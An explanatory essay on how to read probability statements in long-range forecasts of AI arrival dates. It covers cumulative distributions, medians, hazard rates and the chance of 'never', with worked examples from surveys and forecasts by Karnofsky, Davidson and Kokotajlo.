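# What stated probabilities mean in long-range forecasts of transformative technology

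## What does "a 50 percent chance by 2040" say?

People who forecast large technological changes often attach a probability to a date, such as a 10 percent chance that a technology will arrive within 20 years, or a 50 percent chance that it will arrive by 2047. Climate scientists, intelligence analysts and people who follow quantum computing make similar claims, but the richest record concerns advanced artificial intelligence, where researchers have collected guesses about dates for half a century. *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) describes a poll from the early 1970s in which Donald Michie asked 67 British and American computer scientists how many years would pass before computers showed intelligence at adult human level.

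The event in such a forecast is the *milestone*, and the date when it happens is the *arrival date*. Forecasters treat the arrival date as an uncertain quantity that can also be "never". A *threshold statement* gives the probability that the arrival date falls on or before a named date. "A 50 percent chance by 2040" is a threshold statement that leaves out most of its parts, including the milestone.

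### One forecast as a curve

Suppose that at the end of 2026 a forecaster gives a milestone a 10 percent chance of arriving by 2030, 50 percent by 2040 and 70 percent by 2060. The remaining 30 percent is the chance that it arrives after 2060 or never. "By 2030" here means by the end of that year. A forecaster who means the start of the year is making a slightly different claim.

F(t) is the probability that the milestone has arrived by time t, and statisticians call F the *cumulative distribution function*. The invented forecast fixes three points on it: F(2030) = 0.10, F(2040) = 0.50 and F(2060) = 0.70. F starts at zero at the end of 2026. It can't fall, because a milestone that has arrived by 2040 has also arrived by 2045. So anyone who gives 50 percent by 2040 is committed to at least 50 percent by every later date and at most 50 percent by every earlier one.

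A reader can go up from a date on the graph of F to find a probability, or across from a probability to find a date, called a *percentile*. *Related Distributions*, a page in the statistics handbook of the US standards institute NIST, calls the inverse of F the "percent point function". In the example, the 10th percentile is 2030, the 50th, or *median*, is 2040, and the 70th is 2060. The technology is as likely to arrive by the median date as it is to arrive later or never.

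Subtraction gives the probability of arrival between two dates. For the years 2031 to 2040 it is F(2040) − F(2030), or 40 percent.

| Years | Chance of arrival in them | F at the end | Average per year | Chance of arrival in them, if none before |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2027–2030 | 10% | 10% | 2.5% | 10% |
| 2031–2040 | 40% | 50% | 4% | 44% |
| 2041–2060 | 20% | 70% | 1% | 40% |
| After 2060, or never | 30% | – | – | – |

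The yearly averages assume that the 40 percent is spread evenly across the 2030s. This simplifies the arithmetic, but the forecaster has not said how the probability is distributed within the decade.

### The 30 percent at the end

"Later or never" combines two possibilities, and the forecast implies only that the probability of *never* is at most 30 percent. Suppose the forecaster puts 10 percent on arrival after 2060 and 20 percent on never. F then rises towards 0.80, so the probability of arrival doesn't reach 90 percent by any date, and the 90th percentile doesn't exist. If the forecaster had put only 5 percent on never, F would reach 0.90 at some date after 2060, but the three stated points don't determine which. A reader of the original forecast can't name a 90th percentile in either case.

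Medical statisticians have the same problem with patients whom a treatment cures, and who will therefore never suffer the event that a study is waiting for. *A Tutorial for Evaluating Cure Model Appropriateness* (2026) splits the population into cured and uncured groups. Carried over to forecasts, with p for the probability of never, the split gives

F(t) = (1 − p) × F₀(t),

where F₀ is the distribution of arrival dates on the assumption that the milestone arrives at some point. Statisticians call an F that levels off below 1 "improper", though *Unified formulas for conditional quantities and transportation functionals* (2026) treats the label as a matter of terminology: the missing probability sits at t = infinity, and once it is counted the total is 1 again.

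If p is 20 percent, F₀(2040) is 0.50 / 0.80, or 62.5 percent, and on the even spread F₀ passes one half during 2038. "50 percent by 2040" and "if it ever comes, 50 percent by some time in 2038" can therefore express the same opinion. *What Do You Mean by a Two-Year AGI Timeline?*, a short online note, points out that any nonzero probability that the technology never arrives makes the average arrival date infinite or undefined, but the median still exists as long as F reaches one half.

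Some survey respondents give forecasts with no 90th percentile. In 2012 and 2013 Müller and Bostrom asked four groups of AI researchers and theorists for the years by which they saw a 10, 50 and 90 percent chance that machines could do most human professions as well as a typical person. Respondents could choose any year up to 5000 or "never". Two people chose "never" for the 10 percent level, seven for the 50 percent level and 28 (16.5 percent) for the 90 percent level. Someone who chose "never" at 90 percent may well expect the milestone to arrive, because the answer implies only a chance of at least 10 percent that it won't. Müller and Bostrom left these answers out of their averages, so their published dates for the 90 percent level cover only the people who gave a date, and make the whole sample look more confident than it was.

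Forecasts without percentages don't show how confident the respondents were. At a 2006 conference at Dartmouth College, 50 of 123 participants answered "never" when asked how soon machines could simulate every aspect of human intelligence. Some of them may have been certain, and others may have thought "never" slightly more likely than not.

### "In 2040" and "at least 10 percent"

On the even spread, the invented forecaster gives the milestone a 50 percent chance of arriving *by* 2040 and a 4 percent chance of arriving *in* 2040. Readers easily confuse the two. Doyle, Johnston and colleagues (2011), in *The Communication of Uncertain Scientific Advice During Natural Hazard Events*, told scientists and emergency staff that volcanologists saw a 68–88 percent chance of an explosive eruption "in" or "within" the next 10 years. They then asked them to rate the likelihood of an eruption in particular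 years. An even spread would give each year 7 to 9 percent. Yet about 65 percent of the "within" group rated an eruption in year 1 as "likely" or higher, which suggests that many of them applied the ten-year figure to the single year.

Doyle and colleagues were more interested in a second pattern, in which some readers rated the event as more likely in year 10 than in year 1. Of the people who read "in the next 10 years", 23 did this and six rated year 10 as less likely. With "within", the split was 16 to eight and not statistically significant. They took equal ratings as the correct answer, which is a little strict because a total for ten years doesn't specify how the chance is spread across them, but nothing in the wording favoured the last year either. The results are preliminary and come from one example statement.

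Adding "at least" to a probability changes the claim. "10 percent by 2030" means F(2030) = 0.10, which implies a 90 percent chance that the technology doesn't arrive by then. "At least 10 percent by 2030" means F(2030) ≥ 0.10, which someone who believes the chance is 60 percent could also truthfully say. It puts the 10th percentile of the arrival date at 2030 or earlier.

Readers may take a stated number to mean "at least" that number. Mandel and Kelly (2024), in *When Half Is at Least 50%*, ran three experiments, with 902, 431 and 755 participants, using a forecast that half of a threatened group would survive, or that half would die. Participants' estimates of the number of survivors shifted in the direction expected if they read "half" as "half or more". In two of the experiments, more numerate participants leaned further towards that reading, so carelessness probably doesn't explain it.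 The experiments used numbers of people, and readers may not treat a bare "10 percent chance" the same way. Still, forecasters can avoid the ambiguity by writing "at least" when they mean a minimum and "best estimate" when they mean that.

### Density, mode, hazard and interval

The *density* is the probability per unit of time, or the slope of F. In the example it averages 4 percent a year through the 2030s and 1 percent a year for the two decades after. The *mode* is the most probable year. On the even spread, the ten years from 2031 to 2040 tie for the mode. If the forecaster thought 2035 slightly likelier than its neighbours, at 5 percent, then 2035 would be the mode. There would still be a 95 percent chance that the milestone does not arrive in 2035, and roughly a 70 percent chance that it has not arrived by the end of that year.

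The *hazard rate* is the rate of arrival at a given time, provided that the milestone has not already arrived. NIST gives the formula as the density divided by 1 − F. In 2031 it is 4/90, or about 4.4 percent. In 2040 it is 4/54, or about 7.4 percent. The density hasn't changed, but less probability remains, so the same 4 points are a larger share of it. In 2041 the hazard rate drops to 1/50, or 2 percent.

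If the hazard stays constant, however small it is, F eventually approaches 1. At 2 percent a year, the chance that the milestone has not arrived is about 13 percent after a century and keeps shrinking towards zero. A forecaster who gives real weight to "never" must therefore expect the hazard to fall towards zero at some point, perhaps because the milestone turns out to be impossible or because people stop trying.

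An *80 percent interval* runs from the 10th percentile to the 90th. For the invented forecast, it starts in 2030 and has no definite end, though 2030 to 2060 is a 60 percent interval. Published forecasts can also lack a definite end. In Forethought's *Broad Timelines* (2026), the philosopher Toby Ord reads a forecast by Daniel Kokotajlo, an author of the AI 2027 scenario, as an 80 percent interval from 2027 to "some point after 2050".

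### What kind of probability this is

A 50 percent chance by 2040 is a *degree of belief*, meaning how confident a particular person is that the milestone will arrive by then, given what that person knows. It cannot be a frequency, as a coin's probability can, because the milestone arrives at most once and we have no parallel worlds in which to count how often it came by 2040. In Scientific American's *Probability Probably Doesn’t Exist* (2024), the statistician David Spiegelhalter describes flipping a coin, peeking at it, covering it up and asking the audience for *their* probability of heads. They still answer one half, reluctantly, though the outcome is settled and Spiegelhalter already knows it. Two forecasters can likewise give 50 and 20 percent for the same milestone without either having misread anything, because there is no "probability-ometer" to read.

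Betting is one way to give the number a meaning. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Interpretations of Probability* sets out an account, made famous by Bruno de Finetti, in which your probability for an event is the price at which you would be equally willing to buy or sell a ticket that pays $1 if the event happens and nothing otherwise. Our forecaster should therefore regard 50 cents as a fair price for a ticket that pays $1 if the milestone arrives by 2040.

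Prices also have to be consistent with each other. Suppose the forecaster priced "by 2030" at 10 cents and "2031 to 2040" at 40 cents, but "by 2040" at only 45. A trader could buy the "by 2040" ticket from the forecaster for 45 cents and sell the forecaster the other two for 50. Whatever happens, the payouts cancel and the trader keeps 5 cents. Philosophers call such a set of bets a Dutch book. A standard argument that degrees of belief should obey the rules of probability is that breaking those rules makes a Dutch book possible.

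Actual bets measure belief badly when the event would change what the winnings are worth. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that during the solar eclipse of August 1999, a man in Britain bet that the world would end and stood to win a million pounds. A milestone that upends the economy causes a milder version of the same problem. The usual solution is to ask what price the person considers fair for the bet, whether or not any money changes hands.

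*Calibration* is the match between stated probabilities and how often the events happen. In *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian* (1982), Dawid calls forecasters well calibrated if, in the long run, 30 percent of the events to which they assign a 30 percent probability happen. The events can be unrelated, so about half of a pool of statements about batteries, vaccines and chips should come true if each was given a 50 percent chance. The test also applies to intervals, and 80 percent intervals should contain the true value four times in five.

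Calibration is a property of a set of forecasts, so a single outcome cannot establish or refute it. If the milestone arrives in 2036, that does not show that the person who said 50 percent was right or that the person who said 20 percent was wrong. Calibration alone also does not make forecasts useful. Dawid notes that a weather forecaster who quoted the long-run frequency of rain every day would be perfectly calibrated, but those forecasts would not help anyone decide whether to carry an umbrella.

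### The parts of a complete statement

Neither test works until people agree on what would count as the event. Muehlhauser (2019), in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, went through past long-range forecasting exercises for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy and found that forecasters had often worded their forecasts too imprecisely for anyone to judge, and had rarely put numbers on their confidence. A complete threshold statement has six parts, and Müller and Bostrom's survey supplies all of them:

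| Part | In the survey |
|---|---|
| Milestone | Machines able to do most human professions no worse than a typical person does |
| Date | 2040 |
| Probability | 50 percent |
| Conditions | Scientific activity continues without major negative disruption |
| Whose belief | The median answer among 170 respondents, of 549 invited |
| When stated | November 2012 to mid-2013 |

The meaning of such a forecast depends most on how the milestone is defined. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) summarises a later survey in which the median date was 2047 or 2116, depending on which of two definitions of very capable AI the question used. Even a careful definition can be ambiguous. Müller and Bostrom concede that they might have done better to specify what they meant by "most", and whether they meant most kinds of profession or the professions in which most people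 work. Ord warns that if the milestone is vague enough, people may struggle to name the year it arrived even after that year has passed.

Conditions are easy to drop when someone repeats a forecast. The survey told respondents to set aside wars, collapses and anything else that might badly disrupt science, so their 50 percent applies only if none of this happens. Anyone who thinks such a disruption is fairly likely, and likely to delay the milestone, should give a lower unconditional probability for 2040. The "never" answers are subject to the same condition, so they exclude cases in which a catastrophe permanently stops the research.

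It matters whose belief the probability expresses, because a group's median may not be the considered view of any member. The date of the statement matters too, because it determines what evidence was available and how long a period the forecast covers. A forecast of "50 percent by 2040" covers about 28 years if someone made it in 2012, but 14 years if someone makes it at the end of 2026.

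## How much does one threshold fix about the arrival date?

Suppose someone gives a technology a 10 percent chance of arriving within 20 years. If we count time from today, the cumulative probability F is 0.10 at year 20. Many readers will also want a median, but they can't deduce one from this forecast alone, because any curve that passes through that point and never falls is compatible with it.

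Two forecasters could both give a 10 percent chance of arrival within 20 years and have very different medians. One thinks arrival depends almost entirely on an experiment that will report in year 21 and will probably succeed, so this person's median is year 21. The other thinks the technology will either arrive within 20 years or turn out to be impossible, so F stays at 10 percent after year 20 and the median is never. A forecast of exactly 10 percent within 20 years rules out only a median of 20 years or less, and a forecast of "at least 10 percent within 20 years" doesn't rule out any median.

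The threshold constrains the average arrival date just as loosely. The average must be at least 18 years away, which is where it falls if a tenth of the probability is on today and the rest is just after year 20, but it has no upper limit.

### Adding a second threshold

Suppose the same person also gives a 50 percent chance within 40 years. Then 40 percent of the probability falls between years 20 and 40, and the cumulative probability F stays between 10 and 50 percent during that period. A reader who guesses 30 percent for year 30 can be wrong by at most 20 points. But the 40 percent could fall almost entirely in year 21 or in year 39. After year 40, F could stay at 50 percent forever or reach 100 percent within a year, so the 90th percentile could come soon after year 40, much later, or never.

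Each further threshold splits one period in two and fixes only how much probability falls in each part.

### What an assumed shape adds

To get a median from one threshold, a reader has to assume something about the hazard. It helps to add the hazard up over time. If H(t) is the total from today to time t, then

1 − F(t) = e^(−H(t)).

A "10 percent within 20 years" forecast means that the cumulative hazard H(20) is −ln 0.9, or about 0.105. The median arrival time is when H reaches ln 2, or about 0.693, which is 6.58 times as much. If the hazard is constant, H grows in proportion to time, so the median is 6.58 × 20, or about 132 years away.

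Even a vague belief about how the hazard changes over time narrows the range for the median. If the hazard never falls, H grows at least as fast after year 20 as it did on average before, so the median is at most 132 years away. If the hazard never rises, the median is at least 132 years away.

With a *constant hazard*, 1 − F(t) = e^(−λt), and λ is 0.105/20, or 0.53 percent a year. This suits an event that happens at random at a known rate, like the decay of an atom, where an observer learns nothing about the rate by waiting. Research is rarely like that, but a constant hazard keeps the yearly chance of success the same however long the research has failed. In *Semi-Informative Priors Over AI Timelines* (2021), a report for Open Philanthropy, Tom Davidson points out that a yearly chance of 1 in 300 may be a sensible belief at the outset but would not be after 10,000 years of failure.

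A *linearly rising hazard* starts at zero and grows by the same amount every year. H then grows with the square of time, which gives a Weibull curve,

1 − F(t) = e^(−(t/s)²),

with s at about 61.6 years. The median is 20 × √6.58, or about 51 years. A rising hazard is plausible when knowledge and resources accumulate, or when researchers must complete several steps in order and have almost no chance of finishing early. It becomes less plausible far into the future, because the forecaster grows ever more confident of success in the coming year the longer success fails to come. Davidson makes the same complaint about the normal distribution: after 500 years of sustained effort without a result, nobody should be growing more confident each year.

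A *lognormal* curve treats the logarithm of the waiting time as normally distributed. If M is the median, σ the standard deviation of the logarithm and Φ the standard normal distribution function, then

F(t) = Φ((ln t − ln M) / σ).

Φ reaches 0.10 at −1.28, so M = 20 × e^(1.28σ), and with σ = 1 the median is about 72 years. The shape is plausible for a forecaster who is unsure of the order of magnitude of the work, perhaps because the total is the product of several uncertain factors. A σ of 1 implies roughly a two-thirds chance that the technology arrives between 27 and 196 years from now. The hazard peaks at about 1.2 percent a year around year 45.

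It matters which quantity is lognormal. Davidson would consider a lognormal over the amount of computation needed, but only for someone with grounds for naming an amount that would almost certainly be enough. If computation grows exponentially, this lognormal becomes a normal distribution over calendar time, and its hazard keeps rising.

A *Laplace-type rule* assumes that the hazard is constant but unknown. Every year without arrival is then evidence that it is low. If the forecaster's beliefs about λ follow an exponential distribution with mean 1/T, averaging e^(−λt) over them gives

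1 − F(t) = T / (T + t).

The threshold requires T = 180, and the median is 180 years away. A distribution of this shape suits a forecaster who knows little except how long people have been trying.

| Shape | 1 − F(t) | Hazard per year | Median | Chance within 100 years | 90th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linearly rising hazard | e^(−(t/61.6)²) | 1.1% in year 20, 5.3% in year 100 | 51 years | 93% | 93 years |
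| Lognormal, σ = 1 | 1 − Φ(ln(t/72)) | rises to 1.2%, then falls | 72 years | 63% | 260 years |
| Constant hazard | e^(−0.00527t) | 0.53% throughout | 132 years | 41% | 437 years |
| Laplace-type | 180/(180 + t) | 0.56% now, 0.28% in year 180 | 180 years | 36% | 1,620 years |

All four curves agree about year 20. Their medians differ by a factor of 3.5 and their 90th percentiles by a factor of 17.

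Naming a family of curves isn't enough to fix the median either. A lognormal with σ = 0.5 has its median at 38 years, and one with σ = 2 has it at 260. In a Weibull curve, where H grows as the k-th power of time, the median is 20 × 6.58^(1/k) years, which is 37 years for k = 3 and 866 years for k = ½. The median approaches year 20 as k increases and grows without limit as k approaches zero, so the Weibull family alone covers the whole range of logically possible medians.

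Assigning some probability to "never" makes the median later. If the forecaster puts 20 percent on never and assumes a constant hazard otherwise, the median moves from 132 to 147 years.

Another option is a flat density, which assigns half a percent to each year. That puts the median at 100 years but makes arrival certain by year 200. Davidson would use a flat density only where arrival is nearly assured by a particular date.

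### Karnofsky's three probabilities

Some real forecasts give enough thresholds to test these shapes. In *Forecasting transformative AI* (2021), Holden Karnofsky, then co-chief executive of Open Philanthropy, put the chance of AI powerful enough to bring about a "qualitatively different future" at more than 10 percent by 2036, about 50 percent by 2060 and about two thirds by 2100. He had in mind particularly AI that could automate essentially all the human work that speeds up science and technology.

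The average hazard between dates a and b is ln[(1 − F(a)) / (1 − F(b))] / (b − a). If the three figures are exact, the results are:

| Period | Chance that the milestone has not arrived | Average hazard per year |
|---|---|---|
| 2021–2036 | falls from 100% to 90% | 0.7% |
| 2036–2060 | falls from 90% to 50% | 2.4% |
| 2060–2100 | falls from 50% to 33% | 1.0% |

The hazard more than triples after 2036 and then drops by more than half. The rise may come only from reading "more than 10 percent" as exactly 10 percent. If Karnofsky's best estimate for 2036 was 23 percent, the hazard could have been a steady 1.8 percent a year from 2021 to 2060. But Karnofsky does give a reason for a slow start in the same essay, writing that forecasts of arrival by 2036 or earlier are especially doubtful because economic growth has not visibly accelerated.

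The later drop in the annual rate doesn't depend on the first figure. A 50 percent chance by 2060 implies an average of 1.8 percent a year until then, and continuing at that rate would bring the total to 75 percent by 2100. Karnofsky gives only two thirds, so the average rate after 2060 must be lower. A 30 percent chance that the milestone never arrives or takes many centuries would produce these numbers, if combined with a steady hazard of about 4.6 percent a year after 2036 in the case where it is achievable sooner. Karnofsky doesn't give that breakdown, and others would fit.

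None of the four shapes in the earlier table fits all three figures. A linearly rising hazard that passes through 10 percent in 2036 has its median within a year of Karnofsky's 2060, but it gives 95 percent by 2100. A lognormal through the first two points still gives 83 percent by 2100. Someone who drew a smooth curve through only the 10 and 50 percent dates would have badly overestimated Karnofsky's confidence that the technology would come this century.

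### A median inferred for Kokotajlo

Readers often have a forecaster's probability for only one date. The AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026) includes forecaster Eli Lifland's history of two people's views, Lifland's own and Daniel Kokotajlo's. Lifland wanted to plot medians, but the earliest records of Kokotajlo's views are threshold statements. In 2018, on the forecasting site Metaculus, Kokotajlo gave a 30 percent chance that machines would match human intelligence by 2040. Lifland reads this as "maybe" a median of about 2070. By early 2020 Kokotajlo had moved to 40 percent by 2040, which Lifland reads as "maybe" a median of about 2050.

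Lifland gives no formula. The shapes above, fitted to each statement and counted in whole years from 2018 and 2020, give these medians:

| Shape | From "30 percent by 2040" (2018) | From "40 percent by 2040" (2020) |
|---|---|---|
| Linearly rising hazard | 2049 | 2043 |
| Lognormal, σ = 1 | 2055 | 2046 |
| Constant hazard | 2061 | 2047 |
| Laplace-type | 2069 | 2050 |
| Lifland's reading | 2070 | 2050 |

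Both of Lifland's figures are close to those given by the Laplace-type rule, with T at about 51 years for the 2018 statement and 30 years for the 2020 one. That may be a coincidence, since Lifland may have been guessing. The medians from the different shapes span 20 years for the 30 percent statement and seven years for the 40 percent one. The closer a stated probability is to 50 percent, the less the median depends on the assumed shape.

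The choice affects how far Kokotajlo's median appears to have moved. Lifland's next entry is 2030, from November 2020, when Kokotajlo put "something like 50% chance" on a "point of no return" by that year. On Lifland's reading, the median moved 40 years earlier in under three years. With a linearly rising hazard, it moved 19 years earlier. Both figures compare different milestones, because a point of no return might not coincide with machines matching human intelligence.

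Lifland's own forecast in July 2022 was about 20 percent by 2036, with a median of about 2050. From the 20 percent alone, the median would have been 2078 under a Laplace-type rule, 2066 under a constant hazard, 2054 under a lognormal with σ = 1, and 2047 under a linearly rising hazard. Lifland's median falls between the last two, so Lifland in 2022 expected the hazard to rise for a few decades, while the conversion of Kokotajlo's 2018 figure fits a hazard that falls from the start. Kokotajlo may well have thought differently, but a reader can't tell that from the 30 percent.

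### From a hazard to a probability

Davidson worked in the opposite direction, from assumptions about the hazard to a probability. The milestone is artificial general intelligence (AGI), which Davidson defines as programs that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, at no greater cost. Davidson asks what someone should believe after going into isolation in 1956, when AI research began, and receiving only a yearly update on the number of researchers, the amount of computation in use and whether AGI exists yet. Davidson uses 2036 as the headline date to allow comparison with a statement Karnofsky made in 2016.

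Davidson starts from Laplace's rule of succession, which Pierre-Simon Laplace devised to estimate the chance that the sun will rise tomorrow. Each year counts as a trial with a constant but unknown chance of success. After N failures and no successes, the rule gives the next trial a chance of 1/(N + 2). By the end of 2020 there had been 64 failures, so the chance for 2021 was 1/66, and if that year failed too, the chance for 2022 was 1/67. The chance that all 16 years up to 2036 fail is

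65/66 × 66/67 × … × 80/81 = 65/81,

which leaves about 20 percent for success. This is the Laplace-type curve again, with T = 65.

Davidson rejects that answer because the same rule, applied in 1956, would have given a 50 percent chance of AGI in the first year of research and 91 percent within ten years. The results also change if a trial is a month instead of a year. The shorter *Report on Semi-Informative Priors* compares the rule to guessing that a month-old building will stand for about another month. People know how long buildings usually last, just as they know that ambitious research rarely succeeds at once.

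The remedy is to replace the 2 in the formula with a larger number, m. The first trial then has a 1/m chance of success, and a trial after N failures has a 1/(N + m) chance. In the earlier curve, T becomes N + m − 1, so doubt from before the research began has the same effect as extra years of failure. With m = 300 and N = 64, T is 363 and the chance of AGI by 2036 is 16/379, or about 4 percent.

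To choose m, Davidson compared AGI with four groups of past developments:

- Ambitious goals of serious scientific fields, which got the most weight. Davidson thought such a field should have at least a 5 percent chance of success in its first 50 years, so m should be at most about 1,000.
- Technologies that transformed work and society. Davidson counted two, the Neolithic and Industrial Revolutions, and assumed that such changes are likelier when technology is advancing quickly. This suggested an m of at least 100.
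- Other exciting technologies that scientists are working towards. Too high a chance for each would predict more breakthroughs than actually occur, which again limits the figure for AGI.
- Notable mathematical conjectures and how long they took to resolve, which Davidson considered the least informative comparison.

Davidson next redefined a trial as about 4 percent growth in the number of researchers, which he assumed was a typical field's annual growth. The number of AI researchers was growing at about 11 percent a year, so each year contained nearly three trials, and the central estimate for 2036 rose from 4 to 8 percent. When he defined trials by growth in computation instead, the estimate was 15 percent.

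Davidson then averaged over the different kinds of trial and gave some weight to AGI being impossible. The weights shift according to how probable AGI by 2020 was under each version of the model.

| Input or result | Low | Central | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of success in the first calendar year | 1/1,000 | 1/300 | 1/100 |
| Date from which failures count | 1956 | 85% on 1956, 15% on about 2000 | 20% on 1956, 80% on about 2000 |
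| Initial weight on trials as calendar years | 50% | 30% | 10% |
| Initial weight on trials as growth in researchers | 30% | 30% | 40% |
| Initial weight on trials as growth in computation | 0% | 30% | 40% |
| Initial weight on AGI being impossible | 20% | 10% | 10% |
| Yearly growth in researchers up to 2036 | 7% | 11% | 16% |
| **AGI by 2036** | **1%** | **8%** | **18%** |
| **AGI by 2100** | **5%** | **20%** | **35%** |

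Shifting the weights can leave someone who was more optimistic about AGI in 1956 less optimistic now. Replying to readers of *Report on semi-informative priors for AI timelines*, a forum post, Davidson supposed that someone starts with 20 percent on "impossible" and 80 percent on Laplace's original rule. That rule gave AGI a very high probability of arriving before 2020, so its failure to arrive raises the weight on "impossible" above 90 percent, and the chance of AGI by 2036 falls below 2 percent. With a first-trial chance of 1/100 instead of 1/2, the weight on "impossible" rises only to 29 percent, and the chance of AGI by 2036 is 6.3 percent.

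Davidson's full curve is much flatter than a reader might guess from its headline figure of 8 percent by 2036. Extending that figure at a constant hazard would give 34 percent by 2100, but Davidson's curve gives 20 percent. Epoch AI's *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* (2022) puts the curve's 10th percentile at about 2044 and its median after 2100. The curve has no 90th percentile, because the weight on "impossible" starts at 10 percent and grows with each failure.

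Karnofsky also gives Davidson's central figure for 2060, 13 percent, and describes Davidson's probabilities as lower than his own, "but not much lower". That is fair for 2036, but Karnofsky's own figure for 2060 is about 50 percent. Karnofsky also relied on other technical reports, and an outside check, *Red-teaming Holden Karnofsky's AI timelines*, concluded that one could justifiably infer such forecasts from their results. A commenter in *Contradict my take on OpenPhil’s past AI beliefs* recalled that one of those reports, which estimated computing needs by comparison with biology, had a median about 30 years away, and that Davidson's median was significantly further away.

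### Objections to the method

Davidson's method deliberately leaves out how capable AI systems are and how quickly they are improving, which many people would consider the best evidence. In 2021 Davidson thought this made the near-term probabilities too high. Ruling out AGI until the end of 2028 would have cut the 8 percent probability for 2036 to about 4 percent. Other omitted evidence, including expert surveys and forecasts based on computing needs, suggested higher probabilities. Davidson offered the result as a starting point for people to adjust, so the omission is a serious objection only to using the 8 percent as a complete forecast.

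Another objection concerns the trials, because research builds on earlier research and its chance of success doesn't stay constant from year to year. A commenter on a forum copy of Epoch AI's explanation, *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”*, doubted that a "first trial" with a sensible probability exists and called the approach useless.

Davidson has three replies. First, a later starting date can exclude the years when success was impossible. Second, a model with several steps in sequence gives yearly chances within a factor of two of the simple model's after 20 to 50 years of research, because nobody in the thought experiment knows how many steps remain. Third, Davidson thinks the inputs affect the answer far more than the mathematical form does. These replies work for someone who has no idea how many steps remain. Anyone who can reasonably estimate that number should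 use it, and the simple model cannot include it. A factor of two is also large here, since it would turn 8 percent into 4 or 16.

The inputs are the weakest part of Davidson's report. Davidson calls the choice of comparisons highly subjective and sets the weights by intuition. Davidson also concedes in the forum replies that knowing AGI had not arrived may have made the range for the first-trial chance too low. The report's reliance on many separate judgements also makes it harder to read. Robin Hanson, one of its reviewers, contrasts ideal mathematical papers in *Review of “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* (2020) with ones that scatter their key assumptions throughout.

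### Testing one person's dates for coherence

A reader can check whether a person's 10, 50 and 90 percent dates are consistent without assuming any shape for the probability distribution. The dates must come in that order. If the 50 percent date is "never", the 90 percent date must be "never" too. Someone who names a year for 90 percent can give at most a 10 percent chance that the milestone never arrives. If one milestone includes another, as doing every job includes doing most jobs, the harder one can't have the earlier date at any probability level.

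Forecasts that pass these tests may still imply strange hazards. If a person's 10, 50 and 90 percent dates are t₁₀, t₅₀ and t₉₀ years away, the average hazard per year is 0.105/t₁₀ up to the first date, 0.588/(t₅₀ − t₁₀) between the first and second, and 1.609/(t₉₀ − t₅₀) between the second and third. If the hazard is constant, the median is 6.6 times as far away as the 10 percent date, and the 90 percent date is 3.3 times as far away as the median.

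| Dates for 10, 50 and 90 percent | Average hazards per year | What the forecaster should be able to explain |
|---|---|---|
| 10, 66 and 219 years | 1.05%, 1.05%, 1.05% | Why nothing changes for two centuries |
| 20, 25 and 60 years | 0.5%, 12%, 4.6% | Why the hazard jumps more than twentyfold after year 20 |
| 20, 40 and 45 years | 0.5%, 2.9%, 32% | Why arrival becomes so likely soon after year 40 |
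| 10, 20 and 200 years | 1.05%, 5.9%, 0.9% | Why the hazard drops to less than a sixth after year 20 |

All of these forecasts obey the rules of probability, and each could have a good explanation. A jump makes sense if a large experimental reactor is due to start up in year 20, or if the forecaster expects computing power to reach a sufficient level by then. A drop makes sense if the current approach will either succeed soon or fail, leaving researchers to find a harder one. Davidson's central figures imply an average hazard of about 0.5 percent a year up to 2036 and 0.2 percent afterwards. The hazard falls partly because Davidson explicitly assumes that the number of researchers and spending on computation will grow more slowly after 2036.

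Small changes in the hazard deserve less attention because people choose round dates and probabilities. The apparent tripling of the hazard in Karnofsky's forecast disappears if "more than 10 percent" meant 23 percent. An average also doesn't show how the hazard changes within a period, so a hazard that climbs smoothly across two periods can have very different averages in each.

Yearly probabilities must be consistent with the probability that the technology never arrives. Davidson illustrates this with a button. Alex thinks there is a 50 percent chance that the button never makes a sound, and a 50 percent chance that it works, in which case each press has an even chance of making a sound. That gives the first press a 25 percent chance. If Alex keeps saying 25 percent after each silent press, the chance of a sound within three presses comes to 58 percent, which is more than the 50 percent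 chance Alex gives to the button working at all. The right figure is about 44 percent, because each silent press should make Alex more confident that the button doesn't work. A forecaster makes the same mistake by giving a technology a 30 percent chance of never arriving and also a 5 percent chance in every year that begins without it. By year 24 the yearly figures imply a 71 percent chance of arrival, but a 30 percent chance of never leaves at most 70 percent.

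## Which year do people mean when they give only one?

People who have a whole distribution in mind often give only one year from it. When someone says "I have a two-year timeline", the listener has to guess which point in the distribution is two years away. According to *What Do You Mean by a Two-Year AGI Timeline?*, most people probably mean the median, because forecasting sites such as Metaculus and surveys of AI researchers define their figures that way. A commenter there said they usually think of the mode, which makes timelines look shorter.

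The year could also be an average, with or without the cases where the technology never arrives, or the year in which someone has set a story. These years can be decades apart for the same forecast.

### Two kinds of average

The mean waiting time equals the area under the curve 1 − F(t), the chance that the milestone has not arrived by time t. If a forecaster puts any probability on "never", say 5 percent, the curve stays at or above 0.05. Every century then adds at least five years to the area, so the mean is infinite. If the forecaster doesn't treat "never" as an infinitely late date, those cases have no waiting time to average, and the mean is undefined.

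The *conditional mean* averages only over the cases in which the milestone arrives. It is usually finite, but it doesn't reflect the probability that the milestone never arrives. Someone who puts 90 percent on never and spreads the other 10 percent evenly over the next decade has a conditional mean of five years from now.

Both averages also depend heavily on the far future. Suppose a forecaster is sure that the milestone will arrive eventually, and moves a 5 percent chance of arrival from 100 years away to 1,100 years away. This makes the mean 50 years later but doesn't change the median if it was less than 100 years away.

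### The most probable year

The mode has a different weakness, which shows up in a forecast that Daniel Kokotajlo made in January 2026. The milestone was AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. As Toby Ord reports for Forethought, Kokotajlo's distribution peaks in 2028, yet gives only a 27 percent chance of arrival by then. The median is 2030, early in the 80 percent interval of 2027 to after 2050 mentioned above. Ord also divides the distribution by US presidential term:

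| Presidential term | Chance of arrival in it | Total by its end |
|---|---|---|
| Current, to January 2029 | 28% | 28% |
| Next, to January 2033 | 35% | 63% |
| The one after, to January 2037 | 13% | 76% |
| Later, if at all | 24% | – |

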